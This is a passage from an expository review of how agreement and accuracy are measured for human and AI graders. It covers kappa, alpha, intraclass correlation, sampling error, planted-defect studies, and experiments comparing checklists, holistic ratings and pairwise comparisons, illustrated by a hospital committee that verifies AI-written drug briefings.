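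*Krippendorff's alpha*, described in Klaus Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*, also allows for missing verdicts and graded scales. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, where some items had three judgements and others only two. If every verifier has given a pass or fail on every item, the choice between alpha and Fleiss' kappa hardly matters, because Rao and Callison-Burch show that alpha then equals kappa plus a small correction that shrinks as the number of verdicts grows. In the committee's first batch, Fleiss' kappa is 0.291 and alpha is 0.294.

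If verifiers award points, the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation*, whose main forms Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out in 1979. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used a form that measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. It is 1 if all graders give each answer the same score, but not if they merely rank the answers in the same order.

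The intraclass correlation has a weakness similar to kappa's. In Lin's experiment, six AI graders marked answers to exam questions. The statistic was 0.466 on one group of questions and about 0.95 on two others, but the graders' scores for the same answer were no further apart in the first group (0.080 of full marks, against 0.092 and 0.085). The statistic was low because all the answers in that group received similar marks, which made the graders' disagreements large relative to the variation between answers.

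### Labels and unfair comparisons

Papers often describe kappa in words, usually on a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called values below zero "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but thought them useful as a guide.

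Other researchers use different cutoffs. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a kappa of 0.67 as below the common 0.70 threshold for substantial agreement, but Landis and Koch would have called it substantial. Under their labels, agreement on the committee's two batches would be "fair" and "almost perfect", despite the same eight disagreements. The labels are even less suitable for AC1, which tends to be higher than kappa for the same verdicts. Vach and Gerke argue against using them for AC1 at all.

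How much agreement is enough depends on the harm a wrong verdict would cause, so the committee can't determine it from a label. A kappa of 0.75 might be enough for an item on the layout of the references but not for one on drug doses.

A more informative approach is to compare an AI grader's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, but the comparison is unfair if the grader is measured against the people's majority verdict and the people are measured against each other individually. Suppose three people and an AI grader are each right 90% of the time on pass-or-fail items, with independent errors. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time. The majority verdict of the three people is right 97.2% of the time, because two people usually outvote one person's error. The AI grader therefore agrees with the majority 87.8% of the time and appears more accurate than the people,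 although it is equally accurate. Even an AI grader that was right only 84% of the time would agree with the majority as often as two people agree with each other.

*M-GATE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between the average of three AI graders and the average of three people, and describes this as at least as high as the correlation of 0.71 between individual people. Averaging removes some noise from both the AI and human scores in the first correlation, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether an AI grader can replace a person.

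A fair method is to compare the AI grader's agreement with individual annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) does this, with a kappa of 0.71 between its AI grader and single annotators, and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) checks whether an AI grader's average kappa falls within one standard deviation of the human average. The committee could also compare the AI grader with the majority vote of a group of annotators, as long as it compares each annotator with the majority vote of a group of the same size that doesn't include that annotator.

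### How many items, and from how many documents

Agreement measured on a sample is uncertain. If *p* is the percentage agreement written as a fraction and *n* is the number of independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 90% agreement on 50 items, the margin is about 8 points either way, so the verifiers' long-run agreement could easily be 83% or 97%. On 500 items, the margin is 2.6 points.

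The formula is valid only if the items are independent, and items from the same document usually aren't. If the clinician misreads the layout of a briefing's Table 1, she may give wrong verdicts on several items. Suppose the 500 items come from 25 briefings with 20 items each. If the verifiers always agreed on all of a briefing's items or on none of them, the committee would effectively have only 25 observations and a margin of about 12 points. With a more plausible correlation of 0.2 between items in the same briefing, the margin would be nearly 6 points, more than twice what the formula gives.

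Published studies often take several checklist items from each AI output. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports 89.3% agreement on 664 items from only 100 outputs. The margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points if the items are independent, but 6 points if verifiers agree on either all or none of the items from each output.

*Resampling by document*, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap, deals with this without anyone having to guess the correlation. A program draws 25 briefings at random from the 25, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each briefing drawn keeps all of its items. The program calculates agreement, or kappa, for this new collection, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the range to report. Drawing single items instead would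 break up the clusters of disagreement and make the range too narrow.

Lin resampled whole exam questions for this reason. The intraclass correlation for the full panel of AI graders was 0.922, with a range from 0.815 to 0.966. The range is wide, despite thousands of verdicts, because there were only 24 questions. Resampling also can't make up for a lack of documents. If all of the committee's items came from one briefing, it would know how well its verifiers agreed on that briefing but very little about how well they would agree on the next one.

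### Recommendations for reporting on AI graders

Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on AI graders reported agreement. The papers differed in how they treated ties, invalid answers and refusals to judge, and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend eleven practices, the first of which is to state what kind of verdict the grader gives, because that determines which statistics make sense.

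For pass-or-fail verdicts, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. Reporting more than one of them adds no evidence, so Rao and Callison-Burch would allow at most one. They recommend reporting percentage agreement together with kappa, which falls below phi when the grader's pass rate differs from the human pass rate.

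The gap between kappa and phi is a weak sign of a difference in pass rates, though. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own example, the grader passes 60% of items and the human 50%, yet kappa is 0.400 and phi 0.408. Printing the two pass rates would make the difference much easier to notice. The full table of counts, which they also ask for, gives both rates. It also shows whether the grader is strict or lenient. Kappa can't show this because it stays the same if the numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails are swapped.

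They also want researchers to report how they handled items the grader declined to judge, such as those with an "uncertain" verdict. Researchers can leave these items out, count them as fails or treat "uncertain" as a third verdict. In a worked example with 100 items, these choices give agreement of 71.4%, 70.0% and 60.0%, and kappas of 0.416, 0.394 and 0.370, respectively. Leaving items out measures the grader only on those that both it and the human judged, so researchers should also report the share of items that remain. A kappa of 0.7 means much less if the grader declined 40% of the items than if it declined 5%. If "uncertain" counts as a third verdict, researchers should state how serious each kind of disagreement is, such as whether "uncertain" against "fail" is as bad as "pass" against "fail".

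Another recommendation is to say whether an agreement figure describes individual verdicts, the average over checklist items or the final decision on each piece of work. Suppose an easy item with a kappa of 0.9 applies to most of the work and a hard one with a kappa of 0.2 rarely applies. Rao and Callison-Burch put kappa at about 0.85 when all the verdicts are pooled, but the average kappa of the two items is 0.55.

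Agreement on the final decision can be even lower. If a briefing must pass all 20 items, the items are independent, and the verifiers agree on each item 92% of the time, as in the committee's first batch, they will agree on whether to accept the briefing only 66% of the time. A report that gave only the 92% would omit the figure that matters most to the committee.

For a panel of AI graders, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend one agreement statistic and a separate table of counts for each grader. They acknowledge that this assumes the human verdicts are reliable, which is doubtful for subjective tasks.

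### Measuring misses and false alarms

Agreement alone can't show how accurate verifiers are. At least two different pairs of verifiers could have produced the counts of 90, 2 and 8 in the first batch. In one pair, each verifier catches 96% of defects and wrongly fails 4% of sound items, and 2% of the items are defective. In the other, each catches half of the defects and wrongly fails 2.3% of sound items, and 7.8% of the items are defective. If errors are independent, both pairs would be expected to give the same counts. Verifiers who share errors would look better than either pair. To tell the pairs apart, someone has to know which items are defective.

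Manufacturers have the same problem with inspectors who accept or reject parts using a go/no-go gauge, and they address it with a study often called an attribute agreement analysis. An engineer measures perhaps 50 parts with a more precise instrument to establish which are within the limits. The set includes good parts, bad parts and several close to the limit, because almost anyone can reject a part that is obviously the wrong size. Several inspectors then judge every part two or three times, in random order and without seeing the engineer's measurements or their own earlier verdicts.

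The engineer can now see whether each inspector gives the same part the same verdict twice, whether the inspectors agree with one another, and how often each one is right. A *miss* is a bad part that an inspector accepts, and a *false alarm* is a good part that an inspector rejects. Manufacturers calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately because a miss may reach a customer, while a false alarm wastes a good part.

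The committee can run the same study on its checklist. Someone who won't be grading takes briefings that are known to be sound and plants defects in some of them. This person might change 214 patients to 412, replace a trial's registered outcome with another, delete a serious side effect or extend the recommendation to patients none of the trials admitted. A few defects should be subtle, such as a percentage that is wrong only in its last decimal place. The verifiers, including any AI grader, then judge all the items without knowing which were altered. The table shows possible results for 40 defective and 60 sound items.

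| | Clinician | Statistician |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 40 defective items | 6 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| False alarms among 60 sound items | 3 (5%) | 9 (15%) |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 91 | 89 |

The clinician is right slightly more often, but the committee would probably prefer the statistician for an item on drug doses, where a miss could harm a patient and a false alarm takes a few minutes to recheck. The committee should also count misses separately for each type of defect, because a verifier who catches every swapped digit may still not notice that side effects were deleted.

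Even if a verifier catches all 40 defects, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 defects with no misses. Planted defects may also be easier to find than those an AI system produces by itself, so the committee should add real errors from earlier briefings as it discovers them.

Lin used a simple version of this method, with an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The empty sheet received zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers received at least 90% of the marks in 285 of 288. These results rule out graders that give marks to any submission, but they don't show how a grader would treat an answer with one dangerous mistake.

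Once the committee knows a verifier's error rates, it can interpret the verdicts on real briefings. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of defects and wrongly fails 5% of sound items. Among 1,000 items of which 20 are defective, this verifier will fail 18 defective items and 49 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of the fails will be false alarms. The committee can also work backwards from the 6.7% of items that failed:

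share of defective items = (share failed − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or 2%. The estimate is sensitive to the error rates when defects are rare. If the false alarm rate were 6% rather than 5%, the same 67 fails would give an estimate of only 0.8%. The committee therefore needs plenty of both sound and defective items in its study.

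## Experiments with human graders: separate items against overall judgement

The hospital committee could have its reviewers mark the six items, or it could find experienced readers and ask for their overall judgement. Researchers in law, education and medicine have compared similar approaches. Their experiments bear on whether graders agree more when they mark separate items and whether their verdicts are better.

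### Evidence that items raise agreement

Graders who give one overall mark often disagree. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. Averaging largely cancels out individual quirks, but most students get one grader and the committee has two.

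Teachers call one mark for the whole work *holistic scoring*, and separate marks for its parts *analytic scoring*. A review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby (2007) found that scoring guides raise agreement, especially if they are analytic, deal with one specific task, and come with sample answers or training. It also concluded that a scoring guide doesn't by itself make the judgements more valid. Nagl cites a study in which law marking remained inconsistent despite shared criteria, because the markers had no process for reconciling their standards.

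*KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with and without a point scheme, using a mock exam in administrative law at the University of Munich. Martin Heidebach, who had set the exam, graded the scripts first. The team then chose 16 that covered the range of marks and gave them to 14 other graders, all of whom had the model solution. Eight also had a scheme that divided the points among the sections of the solution, and a table for converting the total into a mark from 0 to 18. The graders didn't know there were two groups.

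| | Six graders without the scheme | Eight graders with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest mark for a script | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| Largest gap for any script | 11 | 6 |
| Average gap on the five weakest scripts | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Average standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |

The graders with the scheme differed far less from one another, although the two groups were about equally strict on average. The result is slightly stronger than it looks, because the gap between the highest and lowest marks is normally wider among eight marks than among six. In the earlier mock exam, where Hufeld's graders also worked without a scheme, the average gap was 6.47.

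Without the scheme, some students' results would have depended on who graded them. One script received marks from 0 to 6 from the six graders without the scheme, and either 2 or 3 from the eight graders who had it. A pass takes 4 points, so this student would have failed with any grader who had the scheme, but could have passed or failed with the others.

The groups were small, and one erratic grader can widen the gap on every script. Strecker and colleagues got a p-value of 0.013 but don't call the difference significant because they hadn't checked whether the data suited the test. The scheme also wasn't a list of pass-or-fail items. Heidebach left graders a good deal of discretion within the sections that tested legal method, so much of the benefit may have come from fixing how much each section was worth. The team expects a detailed scheme to work less well in exams that depend mainly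 on value judgements.

The experiment provides less evidence about validity. The average mark that graders with the scheme gave each script was typically 0.73 points from Heidebach's own, compared with 1.18 for the other graders. But Heidebach had written the scheme and used it himself, so graders who followed it would come closer to his marks. Strecker and colleagues conclude that the scheme makes grading more objective, but they mostly measured agreement.

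A reference answer can have a similar effect even when graders still give a single verdict. *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation* (Muller, Soldaini and colleagues, 2021) compared crowdworkers' verdicts on full-sentence AI answers with and without a reference answer. With one, all five people judging an answer agreed 55% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was about 0.50. Without one, all five agreed only 16% of the time, compared with 6% if they had tossed coins, and kappa was 0.14.

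Grading smaller units also seems to increase agreement. Nagl describes LeMAJ, a grading system that breaks an AI system's legal answer into short statements and checks each one. Legal experts' agreement was 0.77 when they judged correctness in the usual way and 0.88 when they used these statements. Some of this gain may come from statements too simple for anyone to disagree about.

### Lawyers comparing memos

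The strongest recent evidence for overall judgement also comes from law. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, including rewriting an indemnity clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for a first client interview. Legal experts had already written a checklist of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Most criteria added points for content, structure or style, and some subtracted points for faults such as invented material.

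To compare the two methods, the team needed to know which answers were better without relying on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. The prompts told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 answers at each level for every task.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, who switched methods from one task to the next. On a checklist task, a lawyer scored one answer from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw one answer from each level, two at a time, and chose the better of each pair, with no ties allowed. The lawyers gave 1,539 checklist scores and made 1,530 choices between pairs.

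| | Checklist scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often a lawyer's judgement favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, the team combined all the lawyers' judgements on each task into one ranking of the three levels. The correlation is 1 if this ranking matches the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random rankings average 0. By this measure, the pairwise choices recovered the intended order on most tasks, while the checklist scores did little better than chance.

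Individual choices were much less reliable. The lawyers favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The high correlation comes from pooling, as it did with the 17 professors. Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task. If 17 lawyers each choose correctly 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling checklist scores helps only if the checklist gives better answers more points on average.

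Pairwise choices also didn't produce much agreement between individual lawyers. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different answers. A committee of two reviewers can't expect to be as accurate as a group of 17.

The checklists failed mainly because they rarely separated the levels. When the team compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, both earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. Between "excellent" and "good" answers, the better one earned more points in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. The lawyers' total scores varied widely, so the answers weren't all close to full marks. Lawyers who scored the same answers also agreed only moderately, at 0.442.

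In a sample of five checklists, 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities in the prompts, most often completeness. If an item requires only that a memo mention a filing deadline, a memo that does just that gets the same mark as one that also explains what the client loses by missing it. This may be why so many criteria produced ties.

AI graders showed the same pattern. All eight that Yang and colleagues tested favoured the higher level more often in pairwise choices than in checklist scores. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured it 89.0% of the time in pairwise choices and 46.5% of the time in checklist scores. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%.

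With the checklist, GPT-5.4 scored "excellent" answers above "intermediate" ones on only 37% of tasks, which is worse than chance. The cause was the criteria that subtracted points. On average, "excellent" answers earned 10.3 points and lost 3.0, while "intermediate" ones earned 9.4 and lost 1.9, so the better answers finished slightly behind. When the team ignored the deductions, the 37% rose to 83%. A longer answer gives a grader more places to find faults, so subtracting points for each fault can penalise thorough work. The deductions made little difference to the human graders' results.

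### What the lawyers may have been responding to

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the human comparisons. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers' choices did.

To find out how much length mattered, the team asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the length difference reversed. The "excellent" answer stayed the same, but the other answer was replaced with a longer version, so an "excellent" answer that had been 400 words longer was now about 400 words shorter. The "excellent" answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons and won 43.7% of the new ones.

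Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The win rate fell by 26.7 points, so length accounts for half of that, or 13.3 points. The original advantage over a coin toss was 20.3 points, which leaves 7.0 for everything else. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length (margin of error about 44% to 94%). With length balanced, the "excellent" answers would win about 57% of the time. This is close to the checklists' 54.2%, but the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and nobody scored the lengthened answers with a checklist.

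A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they grew, so the lawyers weren't necessarily biased towards length. But they spent a median of under two minutes comparing two legal memos, which is very little time, and Yang and colleagues accept that they may have relied on shortcuts such as preferring the longer one.

The intended order may not match the answers' actual quality, because it reflects only the instructions, and an answer that a model wrote to be "excellent" can still get the law wrong. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, and GPT-5.4 picked the intended winner in 69 of 100 pairs of "excellent" and "good" answers. But the GPT-5.4 check also used pairwise comparison, so it may have favoured the kind of difference that this method detects.

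All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. When the team mixed the quality levels within an answer, pairwise choices kept a similar advantage, though only GPT-5.4 graded these answers. Nagl adds that nobody had validated the supplied checklists against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which checklists record well. Better checklists might have performed much better.

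When comparing pairs, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of choices, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. This is weak evidence against the popular explanation that experienced lawyers recognise qualities they can't put into a list, since the most senior lawyers should then have done especially well with pairs. Perhaps they were less impressed by length, or disagreed with the model about what makes a memo excellent. The groups were small (7 and 14 lawyers), so the difference may not be reliable.

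The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers scored one answer at a time on separate items when they used the checklist, but gave a single verdict on two answers when they compared pairs. No lawyer gave an overall mark to one answer, which is what the committee's reviewers did when asked whether they trusted the briefing. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on one. The advantage of pairs may therefore come from comparison rather than from overall judgement. The law professors and Hufeld's graders show how unreliable overall marks for single works can be.

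### Checklists and global ratings in medicine

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall ratings of the same performance. In a common type of exam, a student treats an actor playing a patient while an examiner watches. The examiner may tick off steps, such as asking about allergies, or give a *global rating* of how well the student performed.

Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales in simulation-based assessment*, found 45 studies that used both, mostly in simulated surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation. Agreement between raters was about the same, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, and the two kinds of score correlated at 0.76. However, trainees' global ratings were more consistent across tasks, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists. A global rating may capture a general skill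 that a list of steps for one procedure misses.

These results weaken the claim that splitting a verdict always raises agreement. But many global rating scales also split the verdict, with separate ratings for qualities such as instrument handling and the flow of the operation, so the studies often compared two ways of dividing up a performance.

An earlier experiment was less favourable to checklists. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each interviewed two simulated patients. The experienced doctors received the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. A likely reason is that experts ask fewer questions because they know which ones matter, and the checklist gave points for asking.

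The global ratings may also have been wrong, because the three groups' diagnoses didn't differ significantly in accuracy. The examiners could have been rewarding an assured manner, as readers in the experiments on AI answers responded to a confident tone. Even so, the checklist was clearly wrong to treat useful but optional steps as if every good doctor would take them.

### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

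D. Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that this kind of mismatch is unavoidable. A grader could apply a huge number of criteria to a complex piece of work, so any list includes only some of them, and the grader finds out which ones matter only by reading the work. For example, graders don't think about the spelling in an essay until it is bad enough to notice.

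Sadler also points out that criteria overlap and affect one another, so adding up the scores isn't the same as judging the whole. Teachers know of work they consider brilliant that scores only moderately on each criterion, and of work that scores well on every criterion but isn't very good. Longer definitions don't solve this, because they also need interpretation. Sadler would have graders judge the whole work first, then explain the judgement using the criteria relevant to that work.

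Suppose the briefing passes all six of the committee's items, but two of its twelve trials report on the same group of patients. The agent has counted those patients twice, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nobody thought to write an item about this, but the statistician notices it as he reads. The committee can add an item for the next briefing, but that briefing may have a different fault that no item covers, so Sadler is right that the list will never be complete.

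However, the statistician objected that two trials had the same patients, which the clinician can check in the published reports. An expert may need overall judgement to find a fault, but the committee doesn't have to take the expert's word for it. Sadler also wants graders to give reasons, so his argument doesn't support relying on a preference stated without any.

As Nagl objects, a bare preference ranks a script among others but gives no reasons that refer to a standard, no feedback to the writer, and no grade that would stay the same in a different group of scripts. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Yang and colleagues accept that their checklists may still be useful for explaining why one answer is better and for auditing each criterion separately.

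Sadler's own method produces reasons for a judgement but no fixed standard. If the criteria depend on the work being judged, a producer can't know them in advance, and two similar briefings may be judged by different criteria. That may be acceptable in a seminar, where the aim is to teach students to judge quality, but it is harder to defend when the committee has to explain why it accepted one briefing and rejected another.

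The committee can address Sadler's point by adding an open item: "Read the whole briefing and record any other fault that could change the choice of treatment, with the page and the evidence. Fail if a second reviewer confirms one." The first reviewer needs expertise and judgement to find a fault, but the second has a specific fault to check. Yang and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a checklist guides pairwise choices without producing a score. Both ideas still need testing.

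### Ranking work and accepting it

The committee has to decide whether one briefing is good enough to use, but the lawyers comparing memos only had to choose the better of two answers. If two briefings both recommend a dangerous dose, one will still win the comparison.

A good acceptance checklist may be bad at ranking. Every safe aircraft should get the same result on a pilot's checklist, so a passenger can't use the list to find the best one. The ties in Yang and colleagues' experiment were a problem because the aim was to rank the answers. If the aim had been to reject dangerous answers, and all the answers had been competent, ties would have been the right result.

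Similarly, a method can rank work perfectly and still pass work that should fail. Nagl points out that if a grader gives every script three points too many, the grades will still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. On the German scale, that grader would pass scripts that deserve to fail with 1, 2 or 3 points.

Yang and colleagues set no pass mark and didn't label any answers as unacceptable, so their experiment can't show how often either method would accept a harmful memo. The German exam had a pass mark, but no independent record of which students deserved to pass. A direct test would plant known defects in some briefings, give the checklist to half of a group of experts, and ask the others only whether they would accept each briefing. Comparing the two groups' misses and false alarms would show which method is better for deciding what to accept. The checklist might well miss faults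 that experts catch, as happens when software maintainers reject code that has passed all its tests.

Pairwise comparison could also become an acceptance test if the committee compared each new briefing with one that was barely good enough. Someone would first have to decide which briefing that was, and on what grounds. Briefings on different subjects, such as migraine and heart failure, would also be hard to compare. Nagl notes that nobody has tested such comparisons with graders who also give a reason for each criterion.

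The two methods can be used one after the other. If three AI agents each write a briefing on the same trials, the committee can use its checklist to reject any briefing that gives a wrong dose or omits a serious side effect. Several specialists can then compare the remaining briefings in pairs, ideally after the committee has set a common word limit.

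## Experiments with AI graders: which parts of a checklist make verdicts reliable

An AI grader can mark the same answer twice without remembering its first verdict. Researchers can therefore remove one part of a checklist, have the same grader mark the same work again and see whether its verdicts change. This would be harder with lawyers or doctors, who might recognise work they had already judged.

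### From one score to many questions

AI graders used to give each answer one overall score or choose the better of two answers. In 2024, several research teams had them answer yes-or-no questions instead. *InFoBench* (2024) split each instruction to a model into separate requirements and measured the share that the model's answer met. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) describes CheckEval, a 2024 system that broke broad qualities such as fluency into yes-or-no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. People wrote CheckEval's questions, while in TICK a language model generated them from the user's instruction. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), models also used TICK's checklists to improve their own work.

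Yes-or-no questions alone don't reliably bring an AI grader's scores closer to human scores. Hong and colleagues compared CheckEval, which uses such questions, with a single overall score, testing four AI models on four collections of human-scored texts. CheckEval was closer to the human scores in only 9 of the 16 comparisons. On essays by learners of English, it did worse with all four models.

Hong and colleagues' own system, which fixes the checklist in advance and requires evidence for each verdict, did better in most comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini graded student essays, the system's agreement with human scores was 0.71 on a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, compared with 0.46 for both the overall score and CheckEval. But the system had also learned from 200 human-scored essays how to convert its results to the human scale. A similar conversion raised the other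 two methods to 0.54 and 0.55, so about a third of the advantage came from the conversion.

The team also removed parts of the system one at a time. When the grader interpreted the original scoring guide afresh for each text instead of using the fixed checklist, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the collection. Without the evidence requirement, it fell by 0.02 to 0.05. Most of these drops were within the margin of error, but agreement fell in all four collections after each change.

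*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, reports a much larger effect on agreement among AI graders. The correlation between their scores was 0.35 when they rated answers on abstract qualities and 0.82 when they used a fixed list of five to eight specific criteria for each question. The paper attributes the gain to fixing the list before grading, but the criteria also became more specific, which could account for much of the gain. Nobody has yet compared these verdicts with those of human experts.

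### The official answer and the criteria

Lin separated the official answer from the criteria for awarding marks, two parts of a scoring guide that usually come together. Two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six versions then graded every answer sheet three times, including blank and official answer sheets, which produced 3,456 grades. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, while differences between graders explained only 0.2%. Six versions of stronger, more expensive models gave much the same marks.

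Lin then had the six graders mark 12 of the questions again, first without the criteria and then without either the criteria or the official answer, which produced another 1,152 grades. The table compares the results. Its last column gives the typical spread of marks between the six writers on the five questions where their marks had clearly differed.

| What the graders had | Reliability | Rise in average mark | Spread between writers |
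|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 1.6% of full marks | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 7.4% of full marks | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability, although the gap between the strictest and most lenient grader of an answer grew slightly, from 12.2% to 14.5% of full marks. Removing the official answer as well reduced reliability much more.

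Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, which depends on the square of the spread between answers. Part of the fall to 0.628 came from graders giving every answer much the same mark, as they did for the group of questions where reliability was only 0.466. Shrinking the spread to 68% of its earlier size would by itself lower reliability from 0.88 to roughly 0.77. Greater disagreement between graders probably accounts for the rest, since every grader's marks also moved further from those the panel had given with the full guide.

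It makes sense that the marks moved closer together, because a grader that can't tell which of two plausible answers is right has little reason to mark them differently. The spread between writers was 108% of its original size on a mathematics question that the graders could solve themselves, but fell to between 30% and 36% on questions whose answers they could check only against the official answer. Reasoning effort, which had barely affected the graders' marks before, also began to help.

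The experiment is small, and three of the 12 questions never had an official answer. No human examiner marked the answers, so Lin can't show whether removing the criteria moved the marks away from what a person would give. An official answer also partly substitutes for the criteria, because it shows which points an answer should contain.

Even so, the result is consistent with Muller and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers agreed far more when they had a reference answer. It suggests that the hospital committee should put more effort into choosing its sources of truth than into describing levels of quality. The twelve trial reports serve as a reference answer for the figures in Table 1, but there is none for whether the recommendation suits the hospital's patients, so that item needs more careful wording.

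Lin also concludes that one grader is enough, because reliability was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for the panel of six. But this statistic estimates the reliability of a single grader's marks regardless of panel size, so it can't show how much averaging several graders' marks would improve reliability. The gain would be small, though, because single graders are already this consistent.

Longer answers to the same question tended to earn higher marks, as they did with the lawyers. Lin argues that length wasn't the cause. One model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's, yet the two averaged 86.8% and 87.5%. Longer answers to a given question probably covered more of the official answer. The graders also showed no preference for answers from their own model family.

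### One question at a time

A grader given a list of criteria may not judge each one separately. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared their scores for student essays and *InFoBench* answers with existing human scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put every pair of answers in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated.

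On the *InFoBench* answers, tau was only 0.17 for both models when they answered all the questions about a piece of work in one request. It rose to 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama when they answered each question in a separate request. The graders leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered everything together. This resembles the halo effect that Scriven hoped separate items would prevent, and it occurred even though the questions were listed separately.

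Results on the essays were more mixed. Separate requests significantly improved Llama's agreement with people on 11 of 13 criteria. With GPT-4o, they improved agreement on six and reduced it on four.

Huynh and colleagues also tested separate requests with three scored examples and background information added. With GPT-4o, this version always matched human essay scores better than asking everything at once. In one group of essays, tau for word choice rose from 0.44 to 0.55. But Llama did worse with the additions than without them on three essay criteria. On *InFoBench*, the additions made little difference, perhaps because the examples used different questions from those the grader had to answer. The team always added the examples and background together, so it's unclear which helped with the essays.

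Separate items didn't consistently beat an overall score. For the essay question with the most complex scoring guide, GPT-4o was closer to human graders on most of the individual criteria than on the overall mark. For the two questions with simpler guides, the overall mark usually did better unless the team also added examples and background. On *InFoBench*, GPT-4o's tau was 0.54 for overall scores and 0.46 for separate questions. The comparison is rough because the experts scored overall quality from 1 to 5 but answered the separate questions yes or no. Still, it gives the committee no reason to split an item that its verifiers already apply consistently.

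### What the grader does with the wording

Brief examples inside an item seem to help a little. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, such as comparing products or analysing a historical event. Nine people and three AI graders judged reports from commercial research agents. The team measured agreement with the F1 score, averaged over the labels. For each label, this score combines how often a grader is right when it uses the label with how many of the cases deserving that label it finds. Adding a few examples in brackets raised the score by 1 to 3 points out of 100 when verdicts were yes or no.

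Having a language model add qualifications and examples to the criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the additions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If the people had judged by the original wording, a grader that faithfully applied the expanded version was judging by different criteria. For example, if an item requiring the briefing to name every serious side effect gained the phrase "including its frequency, severity and management", a briefing that named them all without those details would fail.

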